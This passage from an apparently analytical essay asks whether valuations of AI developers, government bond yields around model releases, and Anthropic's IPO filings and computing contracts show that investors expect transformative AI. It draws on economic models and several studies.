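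Belief in AGI is the most obvious explanation for these investments, especially in Safe Superintelligence. The company has said it will sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Its investors therefore can't use commercial results to decide whether to fund the next round, as venture investors usually do, although they can still judge its research.

An investor could nonetheless accept a $32 billion valuation without expecting AGI. To earn 15% a year for five years, the stake has to double, so the company's expected value at the end must be $64 billion. A 13% chance of being worth $500 billion, about half of Anthropic's valuation in May, would be enough. But that outcome would return almost 16 times the investment, and Kerr and colleagues found that only 6% of venture-backed start-ups returned even five times. If the chance were 3%, the company would have to be worth more than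 $2 trillion if it succeeded. Investors at $32 billion therefore needed either to have unusual confidence in Sutskever's team or to expect a payoff of the size that people associate with transformative AI.

A start-up's team may also have resale value. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought the start-up's co-founder Noam Shazeer, a leading researcher, back to Google. According to Damodaran's slides, Alphabet lost 5.4% of its market value, more than $100 billion, when its chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, left in 2026 to start a company. That fall is a poor measure of what one researcher is worth, because investors may have been reacting partly to the prospect of a new rival.

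A sale at Character.AI's price would hardly protect an investor who had bought in at $32 billion. If the investor could count on selling the team for $3 billion after a failure, the chance of success needed in the example would fall only from 12.9% to 12.3%. Resale could explain the price only if a buyer would pay close to the full $32 billion. Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, which suggests that such buyers exist. When that failed, it hired the company's chief executive, Daniel Gross, instead. Investors may get nothing when researchers leave this way.

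Investors may also copy one another. Fang, Tao and Li (2025) argue in *Anchoring AI Capabilities in Market Valuations* that OpenAI's valuation became an anchor, a starting figure from which people adjust too little. It rose from $29 billion in early 2023 to about $80 billion a year later, and they think this raised the valuation of every competing laboratory. But their evidence is mostly examples, and a careful investor would also value a new laboratory more highly after seeing how much OpenAI was worth. Investors also distinguished between laboratories, since Safe Superintelligence's valuation was about 3% of Anthropic's in June 2026. A sharp fall in OpenAI's valuation would be a better test. If investors were copying, the new laboratories' valuations should fall with it even when their own research was going well.

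### Buying AI shares as insurance

Prices may also be high because some investors fear what AI will do to their income. An accountant who worries that AI will soon do her job may buy AI shares even if she expects a poor return on average, because the shares would probably do best if AI replaced her. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though they expect to lose money on it.

Chen's model prices AI shares as assets that pay most after a sudden leap in AI, when households most need money. The leap cuts the typical household's consumption by a quarter. Chen assumes that households strongly dislike risk, so an extra dollar after the leap is worth 3.2 times as much to them as before ((1 / 0.75)^4). The dividends of listed AI companies also rise to 3.2 times their previous level, because their share of all dividends grows from 15% to 32% while the economy grows by half. Other companies'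 dividends rise by only 20%.

In the model, AI shares cost twice as much as others if the yearly chance of a leap is 1%. Part of that premium reflects expected profit, since AI dividends grow faster in any case, and the rest reflects fear of what a leap would do to household consumption. Solving the same equations for a leap that leaves consumption unchanged lowers the price ratio from 2.0 to about 1.2, so most of the premium comes from fear.

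A household can be willing to pay a premium for AI shares without thinking the leap is likely, since a yearly chance of 1% is only about 10% over a decade. But the premium shrinks quickly at lower probabilities. AI shares cost 1.4 times as much as others at 0.5% a year, and 1.1 times as much at 0.1%.

Real AI shares may be poor insurance, because the model's shares represent all listed AI companies together, whereas a single company such as Anthropic could lose to a rival just as AI transformed the economy. Governments might also tax AI companies and give the money to households. In the model, this lowers AI share prices because households that expect help need less insurance.

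There is little direct evidence that people buy AI shares for this reason. The paper notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015, but it attributes part of the gap to faster earnings growth. In the preface, Chen warns that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, though that proposition is about whether households would block AI development, not about share prices. A survey could test the idea by comparing how many AI shares people own when they have similar incomes but their jobs differ in exposure to AI.

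If enough investors bought Anthropic's listed shares as insurance, they would accept a lower return, and less revenue would justify the price. At a return of 8% a year instead of 12%, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires about $430 billion of revenue in 2036, or growth of 20% a year.

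## What bond prices say about investors' expectations

Government bond prices reflect what investors expect AI to do to the economy more clearly than an AI developer's share price does, because a government bond's return doesn't depend on which company succeeds. A bond is a loan that pays fixed sums on fixed dates, and its yield is the yearly return a buyer earns by holding it until the final payment. Some governments also sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The yields on these bonds are real interest rates, which should be unusually high if investors in general expect AI to transform the economy soon.

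### Why expecting transformation should raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues base their test on how people's expectations affect their saving. Suppose a nurse spends $50,000 a year and expects her spending to grow by 20% a year after inflation. She would be spending about $310,000 in ten years, so she has little reason to save now and may prefer to borrow. If she expects AI to kill everyone within ten years, she has no reason to save either. When many people think like her, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to attract the remaining savers.

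The standard formula for the real interest rate is:

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²v

Time preference, ρ, is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ measures people's aversion to uneven consumption. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who spends twice as much. The last term allows for uncertainty about growth, which has variance v. People who are unsure of their future income save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate.

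The table shows the formula's results for 2% and 20% growth, assuming that γ is 1 and that growth typically differs from its average by two percentage points in the ordinary economy and by ten in the transformed one.

| | 2% growth | 20% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Time preference | 1% | 1% |
| Risk of extinction | 0% | 0% |
| Aversion × growth | 2% | 20% |
| Uncertainty | −0.02% | −0.5% |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 20.5% |

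A 1% yearly risk of extinction would add one percentage point to either result. Uncertainty lowers the real rate more if people don't know what the lasting growth rate will be, because the error then builds up year after year. With the same ten-point spread in the lasting growth rate, the deduction on a ten-year bond is five points, and the real rate in the second column falls to 16%.

Growth raises interest rates only if it makes an extra dollar less valuable to people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept a version of this. If AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, they may value an extra dollar as highly as ever and keep saving. The same could happen if people care mainly about how much they have compared with their neighbours.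 Neither objection changes how the risk of extinction affects rates.

### How large a belief would show up in bond yields?

In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish calculated how much various beliefs about AI would raise the 30-year real interest rate. They assumed that transformative AI had a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise economic growth to 30% a year.

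| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

In the 45% case, the predicted rate hardly depends on whether AI turns out well. It is 5.8% if extinction is impossible and 6.3% if extinction is certain to follow, so bond yields can't show whether investors are hopeful or afraid.

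Bond prices are also much less sensitive than share prices to small probabilities. A 5% chance of transforming the economy in ten years accounted for 56% of the $1.11 trillion valuation of the hypothetical developer discussed earlier. Suppose every bond investor shares that belief and expects growth of 20% a year after the transformation and 2% a year otherwise. With γ at 1, the 30-year real rate rises by only about 0.2 percentage points. Even if the fast growth began immediately, the ten-year rate would rise by only 0.4 points. The bond keeps most of its value in the 95% of cases without a transformation, so the other 5% can't change its price much. Low yields are good evidence against a widespread belief that transformation is likely and close, but they can't rule out that investors see a small chance of it, which could be enough to justify a developer's valuation.

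### The evidence that growth raises rates

Economists have struggled to test the link between growth and real rates because most bonds pay a fixed sum regardless of inflation, so finding the real rate requires estimating how much inflation buyers expected. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds where they could, and professional forecasters' inflation predictions for a larger sample of 89 countries. They also adjusted for the risk that a government would default.

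When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by one percentage point, its real interest rate rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point. If that average held for larger changes, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 20% would raise real rates by nearly ten points, but no country in the data came close to such a change. Changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the year-to-year changes in real rates.

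The evidence on extinction is indirect, since nobody can measure how that risk has varied. Chow and colleagues cite research on individuals. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This supports the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, though it doesn't show how bond markets would price a danger to everyone.

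The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the prospect of transformative AI within ten years. Rates have probably risen since. Cape Fear Advisors put the yield on ordinary US government bonds at roughly 5% in their analysis of Anthropic's IPO. If investors expect inflation of 2% to 2.5%, that leaves a real rate of 2.5% to 3%.

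AI may have caused part of this rise. A Reuters columnist argued in May 2026 that AI investment, which Goldman Sachs expected to total $7.6 trillion over five years, was helping to push up borrowing costs, alongside an oil shock. But heavy borrowing for AI could raise rates even if investors did not expect the technology to be transformative. Chow and colleagues' model predicts a real rate of 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI, so today's rate is roughly consistent with bondholders ignoring the possibility. Most bondholders cannot be expecting explosive growth or extinction within about ten years, because that would add six percentage points or more to the rate.

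### How yields moved when developers released new models

Changes in yields over a few weeks can be more informative than their level, because ageing populations and government debt change little in that time. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at how US government bonds moved around major model releases. Their July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates for models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

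Bond yields fell around the release of AI models, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterward. Yields on inflation-linked bonds followed the same pattern. The fall typically began two to three weeks before the release date, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

Andrews and Farboodi then separated good news about AI progress from bad. They checked whether the median predicted date for general AI on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, moved closer or further away around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, and did not change significantly around the 13 where it moved further away.

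Thirty dates is a small sample, and interest rates moved a lot in these years for other reasons. The researchers therefore used three tests to see how often chance alone would produce such a result:

- **Random dates.** They drew 5,000 sets of random trading days, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around those days. This test assumes that developers' release dates within a year are as good as random.
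- **Shifted yields.** They kept the real release dates but slid the record of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for one developer's release prompting another's, but they had to leave out releases after early July 2025.
- **Rankings.** They checked whether the releases that brought forecasts forward the most also had the largest falls in yields.

The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had no connection with yields. Researchers usually want this probability below 0.05. The figures account for testing many bonds at once, which makes a chance result more likely.

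| Releases and test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|
| All, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Good news, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Good news, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Bad news, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| All, rankings | 0.003 | 0.441 |

The evidence for a fall within three weeks of a release is fairly strong, especially after good news. It is weaker for a fall that lasted six weeks, since only one test in the right-hand column gives a figure below 0.05.

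The result could depend on a few dates. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into safe bonds. Dropping any single date makes little difference, and dropping two or three leaves the direction unchanged, though some combinations make the result statistically insignificant. The falls after good news also remained significant for long-term bonds when Andrews and Farboodi drew their random dates from days with central bank meetings, inflation reports or bond auctions.

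But neither the broader stock market nor Nvidia's shares moved much more than usual over the same windows. This is odd, because news that changes the outlook for the whole economy ought to affect the main supplier of AI chips. Nvidia's price swings so widely that a modest effect could go unnoticed, or its shareholders may already have expected the progress that surprised bondholders.

### What a fall in yields could mean

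Under the simple formula, good news about AI should have raised yields. The formula can explain a fall only if bondholders came to expect slower growth or a lower risk of an extreme outcome, or became more uncertain. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign of greater uncertainty, which would have lowered rates more for distant years than for nearer ones. They estimate that the average release lowered rates for periods more than ten years away by 0.098 percentage points. If γ is 2, bondholders would have had to cut their forecast of yearly growth by half that amount, or 0.049 points, to produce this fall. Alternatively, they could have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction, or of an economy so rich that money no longer matters, by 0.098 points.

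Both numbers become implausible when multiplied by 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 percentage points, which is most of the normal growth rate in rich countries. The yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.9 percentage points, so it must have started at 2.9% or higher, which amounts to a chance of almost 60% or more over 30 years. News between releases could have offset some of these declines. Andrews and Farboodi also treat the model's assumptions as implausible and turn to other explanations.

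One possible explanation for low interest rates is that bondholders expect growth but don't expect to share in it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University. In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The gains go to people who own shares and other risky assets. Everyone else expects their work to be worth less, so they save in safe bonds and accept a very low return. The extra return that shareholders require over safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%. In this model, low rates are compatible with a widespread expectation of transformative AI.

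Small changes in assumptions can reverse that result. In the model in Maresca's earlier paper, people competed to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrived, which could put "significant upward pressure" on rates long before any breakthrough. Chow and colleagues also doubt that inequality would keep rates low. They argue that bond prices roughly reflect an average of investors' views weighted by wealth, so people who expect to become very rich should have a large influence, and those people would want to borrow. SoftBank, for example, borrowed part of the money it invested in OpenAI. The disagreement over who sets the price of safe bonds remains unresolved.

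AI could also lower interest rates by adding to the wealth of rich households, which save a large share of it. According to Andrews and Farboodi, Caballero's model of an AI boom includes this effect.

A fall in yields might instead mean that AI has made the government a safer borrower. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, notes that tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending doesn't. If productivity grew by 0.1 percentage points less each year for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending such as pensions and health care. Faster growth would improve the government's finances. The paper calculates that an extra 0.1 points a year would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more and could lower yields by about 0.7 points.

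This explanation requires far less optimism about AI than Maresca's does. If 0.1 points of extra growth can lower yields by 0.7 points, a fall in yields of 0.1 points after a model release requires less than 0.02 points of extra growth. Bondholders could believe that and still expect AI to be a useful but ordinary technology. But the explanation has weaknesses. Congress might spend the extra revenue on tax cuts, as it did in 2001 and 2003. Andrews and Farboodi also found that the price of insurance against an American default didn't move much around the releases, although it should have fallen if investors had started to see the debt as safer.

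The result also depends on which models are studied. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined the releases of 23 open-weight and 24 closed models. In the three weeks after a release, compared with three weeks before, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower for closed models and 11 to 15 higher for open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was roughly zero.

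Open and closed models use much the same technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around releases of both. If bondholders were reacting to the approach of AGI, yields should have moved in the same direction after both. They may instead have been reacting to which companies would benefit. A better closed model mainly helps the company that owns it, whereas an open one lets many firms build their own systems, and those firms may need to borrow. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought AGI forecasts forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with the split between good and bad news that Andrews and Farboodi found. The evidence for higher yields after open releases is weaker than that for lower yields after closed ones, because some checks could not distinguish the rise from the general trend.

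In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, the bond manager PIMCO concludes from market reactions since 2023 that investors have been lowering their expectations for long-run rates. PIMCO attributes this to cautious saving and hopes for better public finances, though it thinks AI may eventually raise growth. PIMCO benefits from the view that AI is good for bonds, but its analysis shows that at least one large bondholder takes AI into account.

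Together, the studies make it likely that bond investors respond to AI news. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors "take seriously" the possibility of transformative AI, but the fiscal explanation doesn't require that. The yield changes are therefore better evidence that bondholders expect AI to matter than that they expect it to transform the economy.

### Growth expectations in companies' spending

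Technology companies' spending on data centres suggests more optimism about AI than bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter infer an AI boom from the capital spending of five large American firms, which was $155 billion in 2022 and may be almost five times that in 2026. In their scenarios, AI makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy.

The method infers what managers expect from how much their companies spend. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* explains that the method assumes companies keep building data centres until one more would earn no profit. If a company builds mainly to keep up with a rival, this assumption fails and the calculation would overstate the boom its managers expect. The method also measures only the expectations of managers at five companies, who may be much more enthusiastic about AI than the average investor.

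The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* finds that all the growth in capital investment by listed American firms since 2024 has come from those that are positive about AI. Investment by the rest has fallen slightly, which leaves more savings for AI companies to borrow. This may be one reason why AI companies' spending hasn't pushed interest rates up further.

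In Wachter and Wachter's model, fast but uncertain growth of about 7% a year raises the safe rate by only half a percentage point, whereas the simple formula with γ at 1 implies a rise of about five points. Wachter and Wachter also find that the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. By itself, that lowers share prices, so developers' high valuations would require even larger expected profits.

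### Why bondholders and AI investors can disagree

Basil Halperin, one of the economists who proposed the interest-rate test, was still discussing in March 2026 why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not appeared in interest rates (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Mercatus Center podcast, 2026). One answer is that different people set bond prices and AI company valuations.

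Suppose 100 investors have $1 billion each. Ten of them think the hypothetical developer has a 10% chance of transforming the economy, and the other 90 think it has none. On the earlier figures, the ten value the company at $1.73 trillion and the rest value it at $0.49 trillion. If the developer wants to raise $5 billion, it can sell every share to the ten optimists at close to their valuation. The other 90 don't buy, and they can't push the price down, because betting against a share means borrowing and selling it, and private shares are very hard to borrow.

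But all 100 investors can trade government bonds, and their average estimate of the chance is only 1%, which would raise the ten-year real rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An analyst would conclude from the developer's valuation that investors see a 10% chance of transformation, but from bond prices that they hardly consider it, because each price reflects the beliefs of the investors who set it.

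A small group of investors could have paid for the AI boom. The funding rounds of 2025 and 2026 listed earlier raised $424 billion, and Kung and Paron put the market value of US government debt at about $32 trillion. Investors with money equal to little more than 1% of that debt could have bought all the shares the developers sold. Not all the buyers were optimists. Some were suppliers, and others may have wanted AI shares as insurance, as in Chen's model.

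The optimists could close the gap by betting against bonds, which is much easier than betting against a private company. Chow and colleagues estimate that a three-percentage-point rise in real rates would cut the price of a fund of long-term government bonds by about 60%, and anyone who had sold the fund short would gain that much. But an optimist who buys the developer's shares at a $1.73 trillion valuation would end up with 29 times their money if the company reached $50 trillion, so someone with a limited amount to invest would choose the shares. A bet against bonds can also lose money for years before it pays off, and it may never pay off if AI causes extinction.

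This argument fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose shares are now listed, so sceptics can borrow and sell them. Sceptics' influence is probably limited for now, because Anthropic's IPO covered only about 6% of the company and most earlier holders usually have to wait before they can sell. As more shares reach the market, the price should move closer to the average investor's view. If it stays high, the most optimistic buyers can't fully explain it.

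## What companies and investors say they expect, and what they commit to spend

Prices are only indirect evidence of what investors expect, but developers and some of their backers have also stated their expectations publicly. They may have reasons to exaggerate. Contracts to buy computing power are a useful check on these statements, because a developer has to pay even if its forecast is wrong.

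### What Anthropic told its new shareholders

Anthropic predicted in a draft of its prospectus that AI would transform the economy more than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did, according to a Reuters report quoted in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* (Gruber, 2026). In the published version, the company says it hopes to "bring forth an age of miracles", as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

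Anthropic's most specific claim is about AI that helps build its successors. The company says its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research. In the November amendment, Rijo reported, it added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold that triggers extra safety rules. This statement deserves more weight than the talk of miracles, since shareholders could sue if Anthropic had no internal estimates to support it. But the threshold concerns the speed of AI research, not economic growth. Faster research might only give Anthropic better models to sell, and its rivals could speed up too.

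Other parts of the prospectus could come from any young company. Anthropic expects its costs to rise and its losses to continue. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it also expects revenue growth to slow, possibly by a lot. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. An investor could find support in the document for buying either because they expect transformative AI or as an ordinary venture investment.

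Anthropic's claim of a $30 trillion market is also ambiguous evidence. That is about a quarter of what the world produces in a year, so the economy would change enormously if AI took over that much work. However, a market-size claim covers all the spending a company might compete for, not the sales it forecasts. Companies with no stake in transformative AI, such as Uber, have also made sweeping claims about the size of their markets.

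### Why risk factors are weak evidence of belief

American companies must list the main dangers to their business before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, while SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

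Lawyers write these lists to protect the company. A shareholder who loses money may sue over a danger the company left out, but has little reason to complain about a listed danger that never materialised. A careful lawyer would therefore mention extinction whether Anthropic's managers thought its probability was 25% or 0.1%. The length of the list is also a poor guide to what managers believe. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that few people expect to cause human extinction.

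Anthropic could hardly have left extinction out of its prospectus, because its staff had already spoken publicly about the risk and silence might have looked like concealment. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the chance of extinction above 10%. Dario Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25%. The prospectus also lists Anthropic's statements about AI risk as a danger to the company, because they "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

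Voluntary statements by Anthropic's leaders are better evidence of what they believe than statements the law requires. In June 2026, days after the company filed its first confidential draft, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro wrote that Claude was producing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged. They expected AI systems eventually to design and train their own successors and urged the whole industry to pause, Fortune (2026) reported.

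Anthropic's shareholders might profit from an industry-wide pause, because every developer could keep selling its current model without paying to train the next one. Calling for a pause just before an IPO may therefore be less costly than it looks, and weaker evidence that the fear is sincere. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic isn't offering to slow down alone, which would cost shareholders far more.

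We can't infer what investors believe from what founders believe. Investors can fund founders who expect superintelligence without expecting it themselves, because those founders build good products.

### What investors say

Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, has said more plainly than any other large investor that he expects transformative AI. In June 2024 he told SoftBank's shareholders that AI 10,000 times more intelligent than people would arrive within about ten years and that achieving it was his purpose in life. That October he estimated that building it would take $9 trillion of investment, an amount he considered reasonable.

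SoftBank has acted on this view. In October 2025 it sold its whole stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion, and Son later said he had cried over the sale but needed the money for OpenAI and other projects. An investor who only wanted to profit from AI had little reason to sell shares in a very profitable chip maker. SoftBank supplied about 14% of the money in the largest funding rounds of 2025 and 2026, and Son's beliefs could explain that share.

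But Son held similar beliefs when he made more ordinary investments. In 2017, while setting up SoftBank's Vision Fund, he predicted that computers would overtake human intelligence within thirty years. The fund went on to buy large stakes in companies such as Uber and the office-rental firm WeWork. His belief in superintelligence may make him willing to invest enormous sums even if it doesn't determine which companies he chooses.

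Vinod Khosla, whose firm put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, has predicted that AI will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, which would be transformative by most definitions. But he made the prediction after the investment had succeeded, and people often remember their reasons for a good decision as more ambitious than they were, so it may not show what he expected in 2019.

Sequoia Capital uses the term AGI for something closer to a product. *2026: This is AGI*, published in January 2026 by its partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". They thought agents that write software for long periods already had it. Start-ups can sell this kind of AGI immediately, and it may have little effect on economic growth. Sequoia helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion round four months later, although its partners had expressed different views about AI.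 David Cahn, another partner, had been asking since 2023 who would pay for all the new data centres, and in 2024 he estimated that the industry needed $600 billion of revenue a year to justify its spending.

Official announcements are more cautious. GIC called Anthropic a "category leader", and ICONIQ, which led the $13 billion round of September 2025, praised its research and its attention to customers. The announcements may understate what the firms' partners hope for, because these firms manage other people's money and some of those people might object to a bet on superintelligence. Khosla and Sequoia have a reason to sound more ambitious, because they also want to impress the founders of AI companies.

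Analysts who advise investors mostly treat Anthropic as an ordinary business. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes names computing and energy as the company's biggest hurdles. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook planned to lower one of its scores for Anthropic if the company had no credible plan to use several suppliers after 2029, a test that could also apply to a car maker.

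Gruber, by contrast, argues that the IPO makes sense only to someone who thinks Anthropic is about to win a race to a "godlike super intelligence". That goes too far, because under the earlier assumptions Anthropic would need about $620 billion of revenue in 2036 to justify the IPO price, which is less than Amazon's annual revenue today.

Funds seldom explain publicly why they turn down an investment. The investors who hesitated over OpenAI's autumn round complained about its cash burn and how little information it gave them, and neither complaint depends on a view about AGI. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, made a similarly commercial case in Fortune (2026) against the AI listings. He argued that the developers had built their products for the top 15% of the market, meaning companies with fast networks, skilled staff and large computing budgets.

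Surveys of professional investors cover more people in less detail. In November 2025, Bank of America asked about 200 fund managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage, and 45% chose an AI bubble. The share who thought companies were investing too much was 20 percentage points higher than the share who thought they were investing too little. A year later, Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had listed despite continuing fears of a bubble.

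These questions are about share prices and spending. A manager who expects AGI within five years could still think that companies are spending too much on it now. It would be more useful to ask managers how likely they think it is that AI will raise economic growth above, say, 10% a year by 2040, and whether they would keep their AI shares if that probability were zero.

### Anthropic's computing contracts

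In its amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure. The total includes some deals it signed in October, after the quarter ended. It had to pay $69.8 billion within twelve months and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. On 10 November it raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its September draft had reported $518 billion, though that figure may have covered fewer kinds of contract.

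The amounts due each year are much smaller than the total. The table uses the later figures, in billions of dollars, and the yearly averages are calculated from them.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | 30 |

At the third quarter's ratio of 58 cents of computing per dollar of revenue, $117 billion of computing a year would correspond to about $200 billion of revenue, roughly what Anthropic forecasts for 2028. So Anthropic has ordered roughly enough computing for its own forecast. Goldman's forecast for 2030 would require more than three times as much.

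Some of the contracts bind Anthropic more firmly than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms of the three largest cloud deals, with amounts in billions of dollars.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Per year | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | 16.5 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | 11.0 | The same; Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
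| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | 6.7 | Anthropic can cancel if Microsoft breaks the contract, or cancel any part that Microsoft has not delivered |

Anthropic owes these suppliers $276.2 billion, 31% of the November total, even if it loses all its customers. Its deal with SpaceX is much easier to leave, requiring only 90 days' notice. The deal costs $1.25 billion a month, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so only about $3.75 billion is committed at any time.

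The $895.4 billion also excludes some spending. Sean reports that Anthropic expects to use another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips between 2028 and 2031, which would take the total above $1 trillion. But Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver, and some are running late. Microsoft told investors in October that part of the capacity it rents from others would arrive later than planned.

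If Anthropic missed a payment, the consequences could go beyond the sum owed. Mills notes that breaking some agreements could put the company in default on others, which could force it to repay debts early and cut off its access to computers.

By a rough calculation, the company would have almost no cash left by the end of 2030 if its revenue stopped growing. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the IPO and private placement raised another $118 billion, for a total of about $250 billion. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year and cash costs other than computing stayed at about $18 billion a year, the company would be short by $21 billion in the first year and $68 billion a year after that. It would have used about $242 billion by the end of 2030, with some $449 billion of contracts still to pay for. If revenue halved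 instead, the money would run out in 2029.

This leaves out interest, tax and equipment, so the actual margin of safety is smaller. Still, the company could meet four years of commitments without growing. The contracts therefore look less like a reckless bet on transformative AI than they do from their total alone.

### How much computing should a developer order?

A developer has to order computing before it knows how much its customers will want. Suppose each block of computing costs 60 and earns 100 if customers use it and nothing otherwise. The developer thinks demand is equally likely to be any whole number of blocks from one to ten.

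Customers will certainly use the first block. There is a 90% chance they will use the second, since they will use it unless demand is only one block. Each further block is less likely to be used than the one before.

| Block | Chance that customers use it | Average income | Average gain after paying 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 | +40 |
| 2 | 90% | 90 | +30 |
| 3 | 80% | 80 | +20 |
| 4 | 70% | 70 | +10 |
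| 5 | 60% | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 50% | 50 | −10 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | −50 |

The developer should order four blocks, since the fifth only breaks even. Demand is four blocks or fewer in 40% of cases, so the best order covers the 40th percentile of forecast demand. The general rule is:

best percentile = (income when used − cost) / income when used = (100 − 60) / 100 = 40%

If there is also a 5% chance that AI transforms the economy and raises demand to 1,000 blocks, average demand rises tenfold, from 5.5 blocks to about 55. But the best order rises only to five blocks. Customers would use an eleventh block only if the transformation happened, so it would earn 5 on average but cost 60. Ordering it would make sense only if a block earned more than 1,200 in the transformed economy.

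A small chance of an enormous outcome can account for most of a share's value, but an order depends on what the developer thinks is fairly likely. Anthropic's contracts are therefore good evidence that its managers see revenue of around $200 billion a year in the late 2020s as a realistic central forecast. They are poor evidence that the managers are hoping for an enormous but unlikely outcome.

A developer can use spare capacity to train models. If that use is worth 30 a block, the best order rises to the 57th percentile of the forecast (40 / 70), which is still near the middle. Developers also order much of their computing for research, so an order can reflect hopes for the next model as well as expected sales.

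A developer with little money of its own has a stronger reason to order too much, because its shareholders keep the gains if demand is high, while its suppliers are left with unpaid bills if demand fails and it goes bankrupt. By July 2026, OpenAI had committed to spend more than $665 billion, about 17 times its annualized third-quarter sales, and it was burning cash. Anthropic's November total was about 13 times its sales, and it had far larger reserves relative to its losses. OpenAI's orders are therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's of how much demand the company expects. But OpenAI's suppliers accepted the orders, which suggests they think it will probably be able to pay.

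### Why people who expect transformative AI don't order more

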